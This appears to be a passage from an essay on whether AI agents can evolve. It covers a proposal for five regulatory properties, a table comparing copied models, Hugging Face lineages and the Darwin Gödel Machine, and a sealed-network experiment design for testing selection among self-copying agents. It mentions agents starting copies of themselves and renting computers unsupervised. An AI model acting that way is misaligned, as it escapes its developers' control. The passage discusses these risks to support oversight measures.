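A ban needs a way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, propose that regulators assess five properties of the whole agent, including its tools and memory, not only the model. The table applies these properties to the cases above.

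| Property | Copies of a company's model | Model families on Hugging Face | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates or starts new copies by itself | No, the company starts them | No, people publish each new model | Partly: agents write successors, but a fixed procedure chooses the parents |
| Keeps changes that later copies inherit | Weights, exactly | Weights, often with further changes | The agent's program |
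| Has a way of producing variants | None in copying | Fine-tuning and merging | Agents edit their own program |
| Faces selection | The company chooses between versions | Developers choose which models to build on | Coding tests |
| Can act on its surroundings | Depends on the tools it has | Depends on the user | Very little, in an isolated environment |

None of the three fully has all five properties. Rana and Singh consider the question urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They suggest that developers of powerful agents keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Developers would release an agent only under fixed limits, including bans on the agent renting computers itself and on the unsupervised release of new copies. Each variant would carry a signature that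 its developers could revoke.

Records of descent may be hard to obtain outside large companies. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's documentation on Hugging Face is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that roughly 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

A system can have all five properties and still hardly evolve, a weakness they share with Lewontin's conditions. An agent might copy itself, rewrite its notes and compete for computing power without the notes affecting how many copies it makes. To show evolution, researchers would need evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

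Researchers could test for natural selection in a sealed network of computers. First they would copy a variant to fresh machines and check that its offspring kept the new feature, since an advantage that came from a fast computer would not pass to copies on other machines. Next they would start ten separate populations, each with equal numbers of the variant and the original, and let both versions multiply without choosing between them. An advantage of 10% per generation would raise the variant's share from 50% to 72% in ten generations. If the variant came out ahead in all ten populations, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in a thousand such experiments.

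To show cumulative selection, the researchers would also have to find a second inherited change that helped only systems that already had the first, and see it spread too. They could test this by removing the first change from the later systems and checking whether the second change's advantage disappeared, much as Lenski and colleagues removed single instructions from programs that performed EQU.
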